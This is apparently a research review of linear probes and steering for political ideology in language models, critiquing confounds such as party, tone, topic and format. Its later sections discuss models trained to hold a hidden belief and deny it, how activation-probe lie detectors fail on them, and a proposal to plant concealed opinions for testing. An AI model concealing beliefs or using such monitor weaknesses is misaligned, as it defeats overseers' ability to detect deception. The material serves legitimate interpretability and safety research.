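In this design, the training prompts differ only in the person's name, so negation, tone, topic and answer position can't confound the probe. But the probe can still use whatever the model associates with that person, and the most useful association is party.

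### How far would party alone get?

Suppose that Congress consists of two equally large parties whose scores don't overlap. For a probe that separates the parties perfectly,

rank correlation = 0.75 + 0.25·r

where r is the average rank correlation within a party. A probe that detects party and nothing else, and so orders the members of each party at random, would reach 0.75. (It would reach 0.87 if it gave everyone in a party exactly the same score, but real activations are never that uniform.)

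The fair baseline for 0.85 is therefore closer to 0.75 than to 0.15. An overall correlation of 0.85 implies a within-party correlation (r) of about 0.4, so the probes seem to capture some differences within parties. This is only an estimate from idealised parties, and Kim and colleagues don't report within-party correlations, even in the appendices. They could also have measured how much party contributes by shuffling the scores among members of the same party and retraining the probes.

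Famous names are a related problem, because a model that has read thousands of articles about Elizabeth Warren can recall her reputation without working out what she might say. Testing on held-out politicians doesn't prevent this, since the model has read about them too. Kim and colleagues note that the model may have memorised the scores themselves, so they test the same probes on other material.

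One of these tests used 400 news outlets, with prompts ending in "[OUTLET] reported that". The rank correlation with human ratings of the outlets' slant was 0.80 for Llama-2, 0.76 for Mistral and 0.72 for Vicuna. Memorised voting scores can't explain these correlations, because outlets don't vote in Congress, but party associations could. A model may associate Fox News with Republicans as readily as it associates a Republican senator with them.

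For 411 political parties outside the United States, the correlation fell to 0.53. It was above 0.84 in New Zealand, Australia, Canada and the United Kingdom, but negative in some other countries. Party names such as "Conservative" and "Green" could raise the correlation in the English-speaking countries, and each country's figure is presumably based on only a few parties.

### The same direction in other tasks

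*Probing Political Ideology in Large Language Models* (Zhang, 2025) used the same kind of probe to steer models during other political tasks. Steering along the probe's direction affected how models judged bias in a text more than it affected their simulated votes. A longer thesis with the same title (Zhang, 2026) gives the details for three models.

In the bias task, a model had to say whether each of 240 statements leaned liberal or conservative. Steering Llama-2 to the left made it call more statements conservative, and steering it to the right made it call more of them liberal. Zhang compares this to confirmation bias, in which a person far to the left sees the centre as right-wing.

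But the effect depends on the model and on how many heads the researcher steers. Zhang tried five head counts, from 8 to 96. By the thesis's reading of its correlations, Llama-2 showed the confirmation-bias pattern at all five and Qwen-2.5 at four, but Llama-3.1 showed it at only one and the reverse pattern at the rest. (The thesis's stated scoring of the labels would imply the opposite signs, but this reading matches its other results for Llama-2.)

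A simple explanation for the reverse pattern is that the direction also makes the answer word "liberal" or "conservative" more likely, which would work against the confirmation-bias effect. Asking the model to answer with a neutral letter, and varying which letter stands for which side, would test this.

In the voting task, models told to answer as a liberal chose Joe Biden no matter how strongly Zhang steered them. Models told to answer as a conservative responded erratically, and rightward steering made Llama-2 more likely to choose Biden over Donald Trump.

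Zhang also applied a direction trained on text to images. Its scores for 550 official portraits correlated at 0.54 with the politicians' voting scores. Zhang notes that voting scores track party closely and that the model may recognise the faces, but argues that the transfer shows a shared representation of identity, party and ideology. A representation of party alone could produce much of the same transfer.

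### Tweets and their authors

Tam trained the party probe on 190,491 tweets by members of Congress. Its AUROC of 0.945 falls only slightly, to 0.935, under cross-validation.

Tam describes five-fold cross-validation but doesn't mention keeping each author's tweets in the same fold. Congress has 535 voting members, so the average author must have contributed hundreds of tweets, and random folds would put nearly every author in both the training and the test data. The probe could then learn to identify a member's party from that member's slogans, home state or favourite hashtag. The dataset includes account names, so holding out whole authors would be easy.

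Topic and tone could explain much of the rest. Tam broke the activations down into sparse features and read the tweets that activated the most informative ones. One Republican feature responds to attacks on the Biden administration and another to crime and inflation. Democratic features respond to voting rights and to advocacy on abortion and guns. These features combine topic and tone, so a probe could separate the parties fairly well without detecting a position on any issue.

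A test for topic would compare tweets by both parties about the same bill. A test for tone would train the probe on tweets from one presidency and test it on tweets from the other, to measure how serious the confound is. The tweets run from September 2016 to February 2023, so each party spent part of that time attacking the other's president. A probe that had learned to associate attacks on the administration with Republicans would tend to fail on tweets from the Trump years.

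The low AUROC in the first few layers, between 0.53 and 0.70, doesn't rule out that the probe relies on words. The probe reads the last token, which at those layers probably contains little information from the rest of the tweet. A word-count classifier would be a better baseline.

### A Republican score for balanced text

Tam (2026), in *The Neutral Mask*, applies the same direction to 84 unfinished sentences, such as "Abortion access in America should be" and "The best way to cook a steak is". Tam ran the sentences through Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and its base version.

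| Text | Average score | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Democratic tweets | −0.086 | – |
| Republican tweets | 0.080 | – |
| 84 prompts, base model | 0.101 | −0.500 to 1.253 |
| 84 prompts, instruction-tuned model | 0.169 | −0.011 to 0.388 |

The instruction-tuned model's average is further to the Republican side than that of the Republican tweets. Yet what it wrote was balanced, with arguments from both sides. (The base model's scores are harder to interpret, as Tam acknowledges, because the probe was trained on the other version.)

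Tam doesn't interpret the offset as hidden Republican views. The five features with recognisable policy content were inactive on all 84 prompts. The feature that contributed most responds to formal writing with numbered points and citations. Of the 20 tweets Tam examined for this feature, 18 were Republican, so a formal style moves the score to the right. Tam concludes that assistant training leaves the model's partisan structure in place but disconnects it from what the model writes.

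Another possible explanation for both the offset and the narrow range of scores is format, not suppressed partisanship. The probe's zero point comes from tweets, and prompts for an assistant are a different kind of text. If the prompts to the instruction-tuned model were in its chat format, they would all end in the same tokens, which could make the activations more alike whatever the subject. The 84 prompts also include science and everyday questions, and almost all of them had positive scores, though a model is unlikely to have a Republican view on subjects as different as evolution and retirement savings.

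Tam's own breakdown of the offset supports the format account less than it seems to. It divides the score into three parts:

0.169 ≈ 0.114 (constant) + 0.041 (features) + 0.013 (error)

Tam attributes the constant, 68 percent of the total, to where congressional tweets fall on the axis. But the average of all tweets must lie between the two party averages, −0.086 and 0.080, so it can't be 0.114. The constant is fitted by the method that extracts the features, and another fit could divide the same offset differently. Putting the tweets into chat format and the 84 prompts into tweet format would test the format explanation directly.

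Training also may not have cut the connection completely, because in Tam's earlier experiments, steering the instruction-tuned model along the full partisan direction changed its positions. When Tam later steered the model along single policy features, its text stayed balanced even though its score moved by up to 1.46, almost nine times the gap between the average Democratic and Republican tweet.

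### Does steering settle what a direction means?

Researchers usually answer doubts about a probe by steering with its direction. If adding the direction changes the politics of what a model writes, the direction seems to represent politics.

Kim and colleagues generated 1,134 short essays at different steering strengths and had GPT-4o rate the ideology of each essay's writer. The correlation between strength and rating was 0.61 for Llama-2, 0.40 for Mistral and 0.38 for Vicuna. *Multilingual Political Views of Large Language Models* (Gurgurov, Trinley and colleagues, 2025) used 1,280 liberal and 1,280 conservative texts to find informative attention heads in Llama-3.1-8B. The best head classified the texts with 90 percent accuracy. Steering along the difference of means in 256 heads shifted the model's answers to the 62-item Political Compass questionnaire in the intended direction.

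The English-trained directions also worked in four other languages, although steering in Turkish could leave more than half of the answers unusable. The directions therefore probably don't depend only on particular English words. They could still reflect tone or topic rather than stance, because tone and topic also carry over between languages.

Steering can reverse a model's stance or change only its register, the style and vocabulary in which it expresses a position, and Tam reports both. The model continued "Medicare for All would" with praise for a fairer system after leftward steering, and with a prediction of a nightmare for taxpayers after rightward steering. Both steered versions opposed repeal when continuing "Repealing Obamacare would", but one quoted a Democratic politician and the other cited medical associations. Tam also found that steering led the model to invent quotations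 from real people.

Kim and colleagues' measure doesn't separate a change in stance from a change in emphasis. In one test, the model wrote essays about a law to promote nuclear energy that it had not seen in training. The unsteered, leftward and rightward examples all support the law, but the leftward one stresses fairness and the climate, while the rightward one stresses independence from Russia and China. GPT-4o's ratings of the writer's ideology had a correlation of 0.48 with steering strength across the essays on this law.

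Even a genuine reversal of stance doesn't show that the direction represents stance. Suppose the direction mixes stance with tone:

w = S + β·V

Adding α·w to the activations adds both parts. If the effects are small enough to add up, the change in the output's stance is

α·(g_S + β·g_V)

where g_S and g_V measure how strongly the output's stance responds to each part. The direction can therefore reverse the model's stance through tone alone. This is likely with a prompt such as "Medicare for All would", because a grim continuation is a verdict against the proposal.

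The clearest reversals in Tam's published examples are for Medicare for All and a $15 minimum wage, both left-wing proposals that sounded worse after rightward steering. A direction that made the tone grimmer would have had the same effect. "Repealing Obamacare" is a better test, because a Republican direction should produce support for repeal and a grim-tone direction should produce opposition. Rightward steering produced opposition. This is only one example, and the model also opposed repeal when Tam removed the partisan direction, so the result doesn't prove that the direction mainly encodes tone.

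A stronger experiment would use many left-wing and right-wing proposals, with human raters scoring each text's stance and tone separately. It would also steer along a tone direction and random directions of the same length. If the partisan direction shifts the model's texts in favour of right-wing proposals and against left-wing ones, while the tone direction shifts both the same way, tone can't fully explain the result. Party still could, since the model may only be predicting what a Republican would say.

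Steering can also fail where a probe works well. In Llama-2, one of the ten most predictive heads is in layer 26, with a correlation of 0.84. But steering the heads in layers 22 to 32 had almost no effect on the ideology of the text. The correlation was −0.02, compared with 0.54 for layers 1 to 21.

### Which checks did each study run?

| Study | Training text | Negation | Tone | Topic | Answer position | Shuffled labels |
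|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kim and colleagues | 552 name prompts, unpaired | Same wording throughout | Same wording throughout | Same wording throughout | No options | Yes |
| Zhang | Name prompts, unpaired | Same wording throughout | Same wording throughout | Same wording throughout | No options | Not reported |
| Tam | 190,491 tweets, unpaired | Not tested | Not tested | Themes inspected, no held-out topic | No options | Not reported |
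| Gurgurov and colleagues | 2,560 texts, no pairing described | Not tested | Not tested | Not tested | No options | Not reported |

The name prompts do best in the table because their wording is constant, but their main weakness is party, which has no column in the table. "No options" applies only to training. Researchers bring the answer format back when they use questionnaires and voting questions to test the effects of steering.

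### The text, the character and the model

A probe could pass every check in the table without measuring what the model favours. Kim and colleagues' labels describe the named lawmaker, Tam's describe a tweet's author, and Gurgurov and colleagues' describe the text, so none of these studies trained a probe on the model's own opinions.

In one example, Kim and colleagues applied their probe word by word as a model wrote a balanced essay about immigration. The probe gave liberal scores while the model described the arguments of people who support immigration, and conservative scores while it described the problems that others see. The probe followed the side under discussion, much as the probes in the Alice experiment followed a quoted speaker. These scores are useful for locating slant in a text, but their average over the essay wouldn't measure the model's opinion.

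The model may also be playing a character. In *Persona Perspectives*, Kozlowski, Mintz and Lee (2026) told Llama 3.1 8B to respond as an American liberal Democrat or as a conservative Republican. They then applied truth and morality probes trained on uncontroversial statements with no persona. The probes stayed fixed, so any change in the scores had to come from the model's activations.

Accuracy on ordinary statements remained high under both personas, except for one type of truth probe, which fell from 97 to 88 percent under the conservative persona. On contested claims, the probes' outputs changed with the persona. For factual claims that liberals tend to accept, the median probability of "true" from an ordinary linear probe was 86 percent with no persona, 98 percent with the liberal persona and well below 50 percent with the conservative one. For conservative moral positions, the median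 probability of "acceptable" ranged across probe types from 3 to 21 percent under the liberal persona and from 67 to 97 percent under the conservative one.

This may explain why Sturgeon and colleagues found that role-play barely changes truth representations. A persona may affect only the claims that its side disputes, not settled facts. But many contested conservative claims, such as denials of climate change, still scored as untrue under the conservative persona.

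Personas also change how politics relates to valence. For each persona, Kozlowski and colleagues built one direction from liberal to conservative and another from good to bad. The cosine between the "liberal" and "good" ends was near zero with no persona, 0.39 with the liberal persona and −0.47 with the conservative one. A political probe could therefore pass a test for tone in the default setting and fail it once the model adopts a persona, so researchers should repeat the test under each persona that matters.

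Without a persona, the probes classed most of the liberal positions as true or acceptable, which matches what the model tends to say. These scores may not reflect the model's own views, because the default assistant may be another character that training has made habitual. The activations also came from the last token before the model's reply, so the probes may have detected the answer it was about to give. These results can't separate a lasting opinion from a planned answer, because the two agree.

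### Learning from tests of lie detectors

To separate them, researchers need a model whose opinion they know but whose answers don't reveal it. Lie-detection researchers face the same problem and solve it by training a model to hold a particular belief and deny it.

Cooney, Africa and Irving trained 13 such models for *Did you lie?* (2026). One kind believes that the user is a woman. When asked to translate a sentence about the user's trip to a bakery into French, it uses the feminine forms and explains why in its written reasoning. But when asked directly about the user's gender, it denies knowing it.

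The translation matters because a false denial is a lie only if the model holds the belief it denies. Training might instead have taught it to give a certain answer to a certain question. Cooney and colleagues reviewed seven families of models that other researchers had trained to hide something, and found limited evidence that the models held the beliefs in question. When a probe fails on such a model, it is unclear whether the probe missed the belief or the model never held it.

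They then tested four detectors and scored them by balanced accuracy, which averages the accuracy on lies and the accuracy on honest answers (50 percent is chance). When a prompt told models to lie, each detector's median score was between 81 and 85 percent. On the models trained to hold a hidden belief, one activation probe fell to 52 percent and another to 65 percent. A judge that read the models' reasoning scored 82 percent, but it had an advantage because the researchers had used that reasoning to verify the beliefs.

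In *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) report that more flexible probes, trained on a larger and more varied dataset, could distinguish true from false denials of a planted goal with an AUROC of up to 0.997.

Detecting lies is different from detecting opinions. *Why Safety Probes Catch Liars But Miss Fanatics* (2026) compares two models with equally hostile behaviour. The probe flagged the deceptive model 96 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent for the model that sincerely believed its hostility was right. A probe that detects concealment could likewise find an opinion on rent caps in a model that hides it and miss the same opinion in a model that states it openly.

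### Planting opinions

The same approach would work for opinions in four steps.

1. Choose about 40 proposals and decide at random which ones the model should favour, with equal numbers of left-wing and right-wing proposals on each side.
2. Train one copy of the model to hold these opinions and another to hold the opposite ones. Teach both to decline when someone asks for their views.
3. Check the opinions with new tasks that depend on them without asking about them, such as drafting a city budget or advising a fictional council. Drop any proposal on which the copies behave alike.
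4. Give both copies the same statements and compare the probe's scores.

Both copies process the same words, so negation, tone, topic and answer position can't explain a difference between their scores. The table shows the results different probes should give if copy A favours a rent cap and copy B opposes it.

| What the probe detects | Pro statement, copy A | Pro statement, copy B | Con statement, copy A | Con statement, copy B |
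|---|---|---|---|---|
| The text's stance | + | + | − | − |
| Agreement with the text | + | − | − | + |
| The model's view of the cap | + | − | + | − |

A probe trained on pro and con pairs should produce the top row, even if it has no surface confounds. Only the other two rows depend on the model's opinion. Assigning the opinions at random is important because if copy A favoured every left-wing proposal, a probe for political camp would produce the same scores as a probe for the model's views.

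Two additions would make the test harder to pass by accident. The first is to train a third copy on the same opinions, but attribute them to a fictional mayor. If a probe scores this copy like copy A, it is detecting a familiar association between the proposal and approval, not the model's own view. The second is to give copies A and B a political persona and check whether the scores follow the persona or the planted opinion.

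Training may also store a planted opinion differently from one that a model picked up from ordinary text, so the probe should work on opinions planted by more than one method. The third step also limits what the test can cover. Cooney and colleagues point out that verifying a hidden belief is itself a form of lie detection, so researchers can only use beliefs that they can detect in some setting. The third step would exclude an opinion that never affected the budget, the advice or anything else the model wrote, so the test couldn't show whether a probe would find it.
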